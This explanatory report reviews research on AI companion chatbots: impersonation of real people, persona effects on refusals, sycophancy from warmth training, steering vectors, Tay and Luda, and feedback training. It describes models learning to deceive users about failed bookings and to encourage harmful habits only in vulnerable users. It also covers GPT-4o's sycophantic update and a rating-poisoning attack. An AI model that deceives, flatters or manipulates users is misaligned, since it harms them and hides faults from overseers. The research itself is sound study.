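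The Daily Dot reported that the character had received only 69 messages, but the family was still distressed that it existed and that a company might profit from it. They also asked Character.AI to block any new copies, which her father would otherwise have had to keep watching for himself.

A companion based on someone who has died could comfort relatives who want one, if the family agrees. Jennifer's family had no say. The creator's reasons are unknown, and the companion may have been a tribute, but the family would still have had good grounds to object.

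In the worst documented case, James Florence, an IT professional in Massachusetts, harassed women he knew for 16 years. *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025) describes how he used one victim's name, image and personal details to build at least three chatbots, which had sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. When asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add "Why don't you come over?", according to court papers quoted in 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*. The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) identifies the victim as a university professor and two of the services he used as CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI.

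Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child abuse images. In July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Many of his victims still get threatening messages from strangers who saw what he posted. He also published fake nude images and home addresses, so it is unclear how much the chatbots contributed to these threats. But unlike a fake profile, a chatbot could impersonate a victim in many conversations at once without his attention. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention any action by the platforms.

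None of the controls that help companion users would have helped this woman, because she could not edit the character or rate its replies, and she might not have known it existed.

Futurism reported in 2025 that Character.AI had tried to keep minors away from copies of real people, but that many harmful characters remained on the platform.

Harm is harder to judge when a user makes a private copy of someone. Diverting Hate's researchers posed as a man who had been turned down by a woman called "Jess", and asked characters on Character.AI, Kindroid and CrushOn.AI to play her. All three did, though Kindroid's character at first protested that it wasn't Jess. CrushOn.AI's Jess said she had wanted him all along, and Kindroid's called her refusal a "stupid, blind mistake".

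The Jess chatbot sends him new messages that he hasn't thought of himself, unlike the conversations people have always imagined with someone who rejected them. Jess would never know about it if he told no one, but a man who has just read, in her name, that she secretly loves him may be more likely to contact her again. Diverting Hate cites the case of a woman who has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's fixation on her.

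### Does dominating a companion affect how people treat others?

In another test, Diverting Hate gave each companion eight commands to give up its personality, opinions and limits. The characters on Character.AI and CrushOn.AI agreed to all eight. Kindroid's character resisted and told the user, "I'm not yours to own." The group argues that a man who gets used to a partner with no will of her own will come to see a real woman's opinions and refusals as an inconvenience. It compares companions to pornography, which it says has already changed what people do during sex.

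Diverting Hate's argument that domination carries over to real women is reasonable, but its test doesn't support it. The researchers sent 102 prompts to three apps and showed that some companions will submit on command. But they played the men themselves and did not measure how any real user treats women. They also cite two studies according to which companion use "may" change what people expect of a partner. A change in expectations would matter, but it doesn't establish a change in behaviour.

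On the other hand, people behave in games in ways they never would elsewhere, and most of them know the difference. For example, the Minion participant who manipulated a companion said they did not manipulate real partners, though this is a self-report after a week of use. Domination might also be an outlet for some people, but that claim needs evidence as much as the opposite one does.

Even a strong correlation between using obedient companions and mistreating women would be hard to interpret, because men who already want to control women may be especially drawn to such companions. These men would treat women worse than other men do even if the companion had no effect on them. A convincing study would have to measure people's attitudes before they started using a companion, follow them for months, and preferably ask their partners as well. An experiment could assign some people a companion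 that refuses unreasonable demands and others one that gives in, then compare how they handle a disagreement with a real person.

Researchers should also study users whose characters are violent towards them. In the violent definitions from Character.AI, this was more common than the user being violent towards the character, so some people may be practising how to put up with a violent boyfriend. Whether that makes them more tolerant of such a man in real life is just as uncertain. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether chatbots amplify these tastes, make them seem normal or simply reflect what romance readers have long enjoyed.

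## Does a user-chosen character or personality make a model less safe?

The eating disorder "coaches" could do harm because the model followed their character definitions closely. Companies also train models to refuse requests for help with violence, crime or self-harm, and this training should limit what any character will do. But the same companies train models to follow instructions, and a character definition is an instruction to play a particular character and stay in that role.

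A user-chosen character usually doesn't conflict with the model's safety training. Oskar, the retired ferry captain, can refuse to help with a crime and stay in character. But a ruthless gang leader would be out of character refusing because somebody might get hurt, so the model has to depart from either its safety training or the character's definition. Even a gentle character can weaken a refusal. *Beware of Your Po!* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Po, the cheerful hero of the film *Kung Fu Panda*. The model used Po's playful tone to justify harmful actions.

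### What happens to a character over 100 rounds

Most tests of characters score the reply to a single question, whereas people talk to companions for months. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of more than 100 rounds (one user message and one reply per round). They tested seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vain hunter Gaston, the clueless office manager Michael Scott and the murderous computer HAL 9000. For comparison, the researchers also ran the same conversations with each model playing no character.

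In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about topics such as its childhood and favourite books. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a travel plan for Lyon. The researchers stopped each conversation at ten points and asked the same 450 test questions each time. These included dangerous questions and harmless ones that sounded dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

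At the start, models given a character refused fewer dangerous requests and more harmless ones than they did without a character. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the dangerous requests, approaching the rate of the ordinary model. Their handling of harmless requests did not improve in the same way, and in the interviews they refused more of them. For example, after 102 rounds as Juno, a sarcastic teenager, Gemini refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address, whereas without a character it described where she lives in the cartoons.

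The models became safer mainly because the characters faded. The characters' knowledge, style and consistency got worse, and their personalities moved towards that of the ordinary model. The models could still read the definition, since even the longest conversations fitted easily within their limits, but the researchers suggest that the growing conversation diluted its effect. So Oskar may slowly become less like his definition even if Ines never edits it. Characters lasted longer in the interviews, which resemble companion chats more than requests for recipes do. Larger models kept their characters better and had a smaller safety gap, but even Gemini had one.

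The test probably overstates the danger of the early replies. An automated judge looked for explicit refusals and counted any other reply to a dangerous question as compliance. When the user asked how to "snipe" a politician, the model playing Michael Scott rambled about exposing politicians who have lost touch with the people. This counted as compliance, though it wouldn't help anyone carry out a shooting. The judge did apply its rule accurately: its labels matched a human's on 98% of a sample of 50 replies.

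The user's questions also came from a fixed list, regardless of what the character had said. Real users encourage the replies they like and rewrite the ones they don't, which could make a character and its risks last much longer.

### Emotional conversations can change a model without a character

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found drift in the opposite direction. Its models began as the ordinary helpful assistant, with no character definition, but some conversations moved them away from that role.

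To measure this, the researchers had three models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. They subtracted the average activations across the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. The further a reply lies along this axis, the more the model is behaving like its usual self. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end, and roles such as ghost and bard lie near the other.

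Other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three models away from it. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, and practical questions tended to bring the assistant back. This probably explains why the characters in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment faded faster when the user asked for recipes and travel plans. Someone who tells a companion about a painful day is sending the kind of message that moves a model away from the assistant.

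In a separate test, models further from the assistant tended to give more harmful replies, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies, so distance alone does not make a character harmful. An unusual character seems to widen the range of things a model might do, and the character's values then affect which of them it does.

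One of the simulated users confided in Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be with them forever and never suggested talking to anybody else. Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation with a limit on how far the activations could move from the assistant:

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations, v for the axis and τ for the lowest position allowed. If the model's position on the axis, ⟨h, v⟩, is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise nothing changes. With this limit, Qwen was still supportive but encouraged the user to seek contact with other people.

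The limit reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% across 1,100 prompts that used a role to elicit them. The models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measured how well a model plays a character, so the limit might still make a companion platform's characters duller.

### Playing villains well

Some developers go beyond a written definition and fine-tune a model to play a character. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each of 95 characters. The original model refused 98.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the fine-tuned copies refused 74.8% on average.

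Some of this loss may come from fine-tuning itself, which can weaken refusals even when the training data is harmless. But the characters clearly mattered, since refusal rates varied widely between the copies. The copy trained as Queen Catherine, a dignified ruler, refused 94% of the requests, and the one trained as the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The copy trained as Gaston refused 44.7%, and the one trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused only 23.5%.

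The researchers then developed a way to avoid much of the loss. For each character, they identified the training examples most likely to weaken refusals and, on those examples, penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They tested this with ten characters and three safety tests. Llama's average refusal rate was 95% before fine-tuning, 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87% after the safer method, and it played the characters about equally well with either method. Results for two other models were similar, though none of the three had more than nine billion parameters, which is small for a commercial chatbot.

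Safety training also affects how models play villains when nobody asks for anything dangerous. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them act out scenes with 211 defined characters, about half of them immoral. All five did worse in scenes with mostly immoral characters. DeepSeek-v3.2, for example, scored 35.6 in those scenes and 44.8 in the others. The models could match how outgoing or anxious a character was defined to be, but they had trouble portraying immoral goals and values.

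Training on human preferences seems to be partly responsible. The researchers compared versions of the model OLMo from before and after this training. The gap between how well the model followed the definitions of moral and immoral characters grew from 2.4 points to 9.7. This is a defect for a novelist, or for an adult who has chosen a dark romance, because the model keeps making the villain nice.

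Jun and colleagues then found a way to strengthen the immoral parts of a character's definition while the model writes, without further training. Scores for following immoral definitions rose from 6.4 to 14.4 on one model and from 15.8 to 24.4 on another. An automated safety filter still flagged very few of the immoral characters' lines, though the share rose from 0.30% to 0.69% on the first model and from 0.22% to 0.50% on the second. This suggests that most of what the method restored was probably ordinary fictional villainy.

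The researchers acknowledge that the method could be misused. In their scenes, the characters talked only to one another, never to a person trying to get something harmful out of them. The filter also checked one line at a time, so it couldn't detect persuasion that builds over a long conversation. The method would also strengthen a character that coaches people to starve themselves, just as it would strengthen the villain of a dark romance.

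### Friendliness can make a model less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendly model is riskier than a neutral one. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the warmer replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

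| Condition | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The user also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| The user also states a false belief | 11.0 |
| The user states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 |
| The user also expresses admiration for the model | 5.2 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task, so 7.4 points is a large increase. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, presumably for particular models and conditions. The warm models were also more likely to agree when users stated false beliefs, a form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth). The gap between the warm and original models was considerably larger when users expressed sadness, which is worrying because many people turn to companions when they are sad. It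 did not change significantly when users told the model they felt close to it.

The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives an example in its summary of the study. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models will say this is a hoax, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" and explain how it could help.

Ibrahim and colleagues also did a good job of ruling out other explanations. Three of the models went through the same training with cold, blunt replies, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The warm models gave shorter replies, but this accounted for only a small part of the difference in accuracy. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before and, apart from the smallest, did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that ran only those checks could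 miss the problem.

The experiment used factual questions because they have clear answers, but much of what people ask a companion does not. The researchers found early signs that warm models also agree too readily when users ask for personal advice. However, few real messages combine sadness, a false belief and a medical question, and a company could train its model on examples of kind disagreement. The results show that a model can be warm without being accurate, but a model that is both may still be possible.

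When users write a character themselves, the results are less clear. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 275 written personas on 13 models with questions that invite the model to agree with an opinion. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. But on almost every model, replies were generally less sycophantic with a persona than without one. Perhaps a definite character, even a kind one, is more likely to have its own views. So the plain assistant may not be the least flattering option for someone who wants honest answers, though a blunt character is usually a better choice than a sweet one.

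### Can a developer change one trait and leave the others alone?

The warm models became less accurate even though nobody had trained them to be inaccurate. Developers want a more precise tool, and a steering vector may be one. To make one, a developer collects replies that show a trait and replies that don't, records the model's activations for both, and subtracts the average for the replies without the trait from the average for those with it. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

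*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that turning a vector up and down moved one Gemma model's rate of sycophancy between 63% and 82%. In that model, a vector made from agreement with false facts worked about as well on agreement with opinions, and vice versa. In a Llama model, each vector worked much better on the kind of sycophancy it was made from. Developers therefore can't assume that a control tested on one model will work the same way on another.

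Some evidence suggests that traits can be changed separately. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that, in a Qwen model, a vector for sycophantic agreement had little effect on how often the model agreed with users who were right, or on how much it praised them. In principle, a user could then have a companion that stops endorsing their mistakes but still compliments them.

Broader tests are less encouraging. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three small models, targeting refusals, false statements and social bias, then checked many other behaviours. Every method had side effects. Steering against false statements shifted one model's political leaning to the right and another's to the left. Social behaviours were the most easily disturbed. These include flattery, claims to human qualities and attempts to prolong the conversation,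 all of which matter in a companion.

These results are compatible because *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looked at closely related behaviours, while Siu and colleagues looked at much more distantly related ones. A developer who checked only for changes in praise would miss a change in the model's political leanings.

Steering can also worsen the behaviour it is meant to improve. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined why steering a model's medical answers sometimes did harm. Activity linked to related behaviours, such as overclaiming or giving in, helped predict which cases would go wrong, though far from perfectly. Some traits may not have a usable vector. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found none for giving in when a user pushes back. According to the same paper, vectors made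 from the usual small sets of examples may fit those examples and little else.

### Which of these changes can users make?

| Method | What it changes | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Written character or instructions | The text that the model reads | Nearly every user |
| Preset personality | Depends on the company | Users choose from the company's list |
| Steering vector | The model's activations as it writes | Companies, and people who run an open model themselves |
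| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Companies, and developers with access to a model or a fine-tuning service |

Fine-tuning generally has the strongest effect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a written profile raised a model's role-playing score from 19.6 to 21.5, while fine-tuning raised it to 27.3. Ibrahim and colleagues found that written instructions to be warm reduced accuracy less, and less consistently, than warmth training did. Still, when users stated false beliefs, the instructions made two of the models up to 12 and 14 points less accurate.

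Written prompts can be stronger than some steering vectors. On a personality test in *PERSONA* (2026), a simple written prompt scored 8.39, an older vector method 8.20 and a new one 8.93. Vectors are attractive mainly because they let a developer set the strength of a trait precisely. Hardly any companion users will have knowingly encountered steering vectors, apart from volunteers in a trial that used them.

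Ordinary users mostly have only the weakest method, written instructions. This limits both the harm they can do by accident and the problems they can fix. The warmth experiment tested written instructions only on the original models, so it doesn't show what happens when a user writes an affectionate character for a model that the company has already trained to be warm. If the companion then starts agreeing with everything, the user can delete the affectionate lines but can't undo the company's training.

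## Can one person's use change the companion for everyone else?

In the study of discriminatory companions, some people who compared their companion to a baby feared that other users were teaching it bad habits. They could be right about a published character, because its creator's edits change it for everyone who talks to it.

Suppose Ines has published a companion called Oskar, and a man spends a month of private conversations teaching him to sneer at women. This doesn't affect Ines's Oskar unless the company trains the model on the man's chats or ratings, or sells them to another company that does. When a companion turns nasty overnight, the more likely causes are a creator's edit, a company's update or random variation in the model's wording.

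### Tay and Luda

People worried about corrupted chatbots often mention Microsoft's Tay and Scatter Lab's Luda. Users corrupted Tay, at least in part, but Luda's hateful remarks came mostly from data that Scatter Lab had collected before anyone talked to the chatbot.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016. CNN (2016) described Tay as "essentially one central program" that picked up new language as people talked to it, so what one user taught it could appear in its replies to another. A few hours after launch, someone on 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, according to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

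Much of Tay's worst output involved no learning. If a user typed "repeat after me", Tay repeated whatever came next, and many of its nastiest tweets were produced this way, according to an article from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. Repeating a sentence once doesn't by itself change what a chatbot tells the next person.

Other offensive tweets came unprompted, and their origin is harder to establish. The retrospective blames the trolls, saying Tay learned their language and then used it with people who asked innocent questions. But New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* points out that Tay had also learned from anonymised public data and from material by professional comedians. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". That answer could have come from the trolls, from the original data or from a chance match between the question and a stock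 phrase. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack", which is fair but incomplete, because Microsoft had also chosen to let one program learn from anonymous strangers in public.

Luda was much closer to a modern companion. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users within weeks. The company withdrew it in January 2021 after complaints that its messages were bigoted towards sexual minorities, disabled people and the #MeToo movement, the South China Morning Post reported.

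In The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021), Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that Luda was a second Tay, saying that it did not immediately learn from its conversations with users. The two cases looked alike because users were swapping advice on how to make Luda a "sex slave" and, according to the article's subheading, people had taught it hate speech.

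The findings of South Korea's privacy regulator support him. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages that 600,000 people had sent through the messaging app KakaoTalk. Luda replied by picking from 100 million real messages written by women in their twenties. In screenshots that users shared, Luda called lesbians disgusting after a user mentioned them. It was probably repeating something a real woman had once typed to someone she knew, rather than an opinion it had picked up from users. The Next Web (2021) also traces the hate speech to this data.

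In another sense, other people had shaped Luda, because the messages it learned from came from users of two earlier Scatter Lab apps, one of which analysed the affection in couples' chats. The regulator found that these users had not properly consented to the new use of their messages, and it fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. Scatter Lab also planned to train Luda on the hostile messages it received, to teach it which remarks were unacceptable. Abusive chats can therefore be useful training data if they are labelled correctly.

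### How feedback training works

Companies today usually update their models in rounds, and users' ratings can supply the labels. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns when a developer repeats the following cycle many times:

1. The current model talks to users.
2. The developer collects the conversations that users rated especially well or especially badly.
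3. Training makes replies like the well-rated ones more likely and replies like the badly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks to users, and the developer collects ratings again.

The repetition matters because a slightly more flattering model gives users slightly more flattering replies to reward in the next round.

For the third step, the researchers used a method called KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024). Many older methods need a user to compare two replies to the same message. KTO needs only a thumbs up or a thumbs down on a single reply, which is what most apps collect. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

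L = E[λ_y − v(x, y)]

The value v of a reply depends on its rating:

v(x, y) = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) after a thumbs up

v(x, y) = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) after a thumbs down

r = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

- x is the text that the model read, and y is its reply.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would give this reply to this text. θ stands for its parameters.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a reference model, a copy that does not change during the training.
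- r is therefore positive if training has made the reply more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
- z₀ is a baseline that measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model.
- σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β controls how quickly the value levels off as r moves away from the baseline.
- λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable replies, and λ_y is whichever of the two applies.
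- E means the average over all rated replies.

Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, z₀ is 0 and training has doubled the probability of a reply. Then r is log 2, or about 0.69, and σ(0.069) is about 0.517. If the reply had a thumbs up, its loss falls from 0.5 to 0.483. If it had a thumbs down, its loss rises to 0.517, and training will push the probability back down. If the model drifts too far from the reference model, the baseline z₀ rises and cancels the gain, so the model can't improve its score by changing indiscriminately.

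The formula has no term for truth or the user's wellbeing, so a thumbs up for a comforting lie counts as much as one for good advice.

KTO offers some protection against bad ratings. It learns little from replies for which r is already extreme, many of which may be mislabelled. Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that when people disagree about two replies to the same text, KTO with equal weights favours the one most of them prefer. But this majority protection works only if everyone is rating replies to the same text. A companion's text usually includes facts about its user, so a model can learn to give different people different replies, and most users will never see or rate the replies that others get.

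### What the models learned

Williams and colleagues tested this in four settings. Language models played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as drinking or theft | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
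| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking fails out of sight | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
| Political questions | Hints at a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, whose safety training had made it behave well in most of these conversations. It began behaving badly within a few rounds of further training, then became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, asked whether she could sell medicine from work to pay for more. The trained model called the plan clever and told her it was proud of her. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

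In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible for the failed booking, because users can't see that it failed, but not for therapy talk, where many people would rather hear an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose descriptions made them seem gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

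The model also learned to distinguish vulnerable users by cues less obvious than the word "gullible". In a follow-up in which half of the users were vulnerable, it used the only difference in the descriptions, which was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by what they wrote next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the rest. Compared with a favourite colour, a companion's months of stored memories would give much better clues about who is vulnerable.

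### Why harming 2% of users can raise the average rating

An invented example shows why the 98% don't outvote the 2%. Suppose 1,000 users are tempted to gamble away their rent, and 980 want someone to talk them out of it while 20 want encouragement. Each user rates the model's reply out of 10.

| What the model does | Rating from the 980 | Rating from the 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks everyone out of gambling | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
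| Encourages everyone to gamble | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 20 | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

Encouraging all 1,000 users sharply lowers the average rating, so the majority's ratings do prevent that. Encouraging only the 20 vulnerable users gives the highest average, because the other 980 get the same advice as before and have no reason to lower their ratings. The gain is the share of vulnerable users times the rise in their ratings, 0.02 × 5 = 0.1, so a company that watched only the average would see a slightly better model.

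The strategy raises the model's score only if the model can distinguish vulnerable users from ordinary ones. The model loses 5 points for each ordinary user it wrongly encourages, the same amount it gains for each vulnerable one, so more than 20 mistakes among the 980 ordinary users would wipe out the gain. Personal details in a chat or a companion's memory matter so much because they can help the model distinguish the two groups.

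The way a developer selects examples can increase a small group's influence. If the developer selects a sixteenth of 1,000 conversations as positive examples, or about 62, all 20 delighted gamblers would be among them. That 2% of users would supply almost a third of the examples. Real ratings may have a similar bias, since most people never rate a conversation and those who do may feel unusually strongly.

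### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the models' scores on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed harmful conversations before each round. Three versions of this filtering used a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm, respectively, and a fourth used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy conversations, the model being trained could still become harmful by learning from borderline ones that the filter let through.

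In the booking setting, filtering changed how the model deceived users. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking errors. The discouragement is arguably worse for users than the false claims, which they would have discovered at the airport.

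Ordinary tests also missed most of the harmful behaviour. Training often left a model's sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged, including when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A test that doesn't simulate vulnerable users is unlikely to detect behaviour that only they encounter.

These results call for caution because the experiments used small models and only simulated users, who may be easier to please than real people. A current model would probably make a much better filter than GPT-4o-mini did, but a current companion model could also manipulate more subtly. The experiments show that ordinary feedback training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products.

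Leaving the shared model unchanged is one way to stop users from affecting one another. *UPSHIFT* (2026) turns one person's feedback from earlier sessions into a steering vector and adds it only when the model replies to that person, so a troll's ratings couldn't affect anyone else's companion. But a user who gives high ratings to encouragement to gamble would still get more of it, and Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to get worse when each user has a separately trained model.

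### Planting a behaviour on purpose

The simulated users were not trying to corrupt the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could do so deliberately, using only messages, upvotes and downvotes. The researchers tried to make a small open model treat an invented animal as real, accept false financial news and tend to write insecure code. In the main tests, the attacker supplied a tenth of the training data.

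In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false claim about the animal 65% of the time, up from 5%, and the false news 81% of the time, up from 34%. Its general knowledge scores hardly changed, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong. Even with only 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

The attack was much weaker, though, when the model answered freely, as a companion does in conversation, instead of taking a multiple-choice test. At the usual volumes of malicious ratings, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run in which half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it gave the planted answer only 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of the model's freely written solutions.

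Hillel and colleagues suspect that it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, a group that wanted crueller or more sexual companions might succeed more easily than one that wanted to spread a rumour, because models can already write cruel and sexual text. The study did not test this. The researchers also fed the malicious ratings straight into training, whereas a commercial service might filter them out first.

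Unreliable ratings are hard to filter out. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that users have no duty to rate consistently, and it proposes a statistical way to estimate how attentively each person rates. This should help with people who click at random. But a determined attacker may look very attentive, so a company would also need to limit how much any one account or coordinated group can contribute.

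### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

The best-known failure of feedback training happened without an attacker, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened in unusual detail.

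OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies, but it did not report how much they contributed.

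Before the release, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, so it was poorly suited to catching a fault that came from pleasing people too much. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

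The update caused broad sycophancy, which was much easier to notice than the targeted kind in the simulations because millions of people could compare screenshots. If ChatGPT had flattered only one user in fifty, it would have seemed normal to most people, and the complaints might have looked like isolated cases.

OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This change should help with advice people soon regret, but it may help less with companions, because a person can be satisfied for years with a relationship that is bad for them.

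### What companion platforms do with ratings

OpenAI says it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train ChatGPT, which many people use as a companion. The evidence about dedicated companion apps is weaker. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 interview with Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, among their examples of companies that release a model, collect feedback and retrain it. The interview is some evidence that their experiment resembles real practice, but it doesn't establish how Replika trains its models in late 2026 or what its competitors do.

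Companies have reason to train on ratings, because ratings cost nothing to collect and a companion that pleases people is likely to keep them subscribed. Still, a company might use ratings only to compare two models or to find faults. A privacy policy that permits training on chats does not show whether the company does so, how much weight it gives to ratings or whether it removes malicious ones.

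Outside researchers can test a finished companion by posing as different kinds of users, but they would have to guess which details the model responds to, and few would think to try a favourite colour. Reading the replies in the training conversations is a better check, but Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained the model can do this.

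## Do companion relationships help or harm the people in them?

People can like a companion that is making them lonelier, so a thumbs up on a reply doesn't show that the companion is good for them. To find that out, researchers have to measure loneliness, mood and wellbeing directly, and their results seem to conflict. Talking to a companion usually makes people feel better for a while, but trials lasting two to four weeks have found little or no lasting benefit. In surveys, the people who rely most on companions tend to be worse off. These findings are easier to reconcile when we know what each study compared.

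### Relief after fifteen minutes

The best evidence for a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024; later published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five 15-minute activities and measured their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
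|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot helped about as much as another person did, while the smaller fall after YouTube could have been chance. The effect was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. The other person was a stranger in the same study, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot helps as much as a friend would. Only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to a person. The researchers had excluded about half of the 601 recruits for failing a question about what the study had asked them, but the results held when those people were included.

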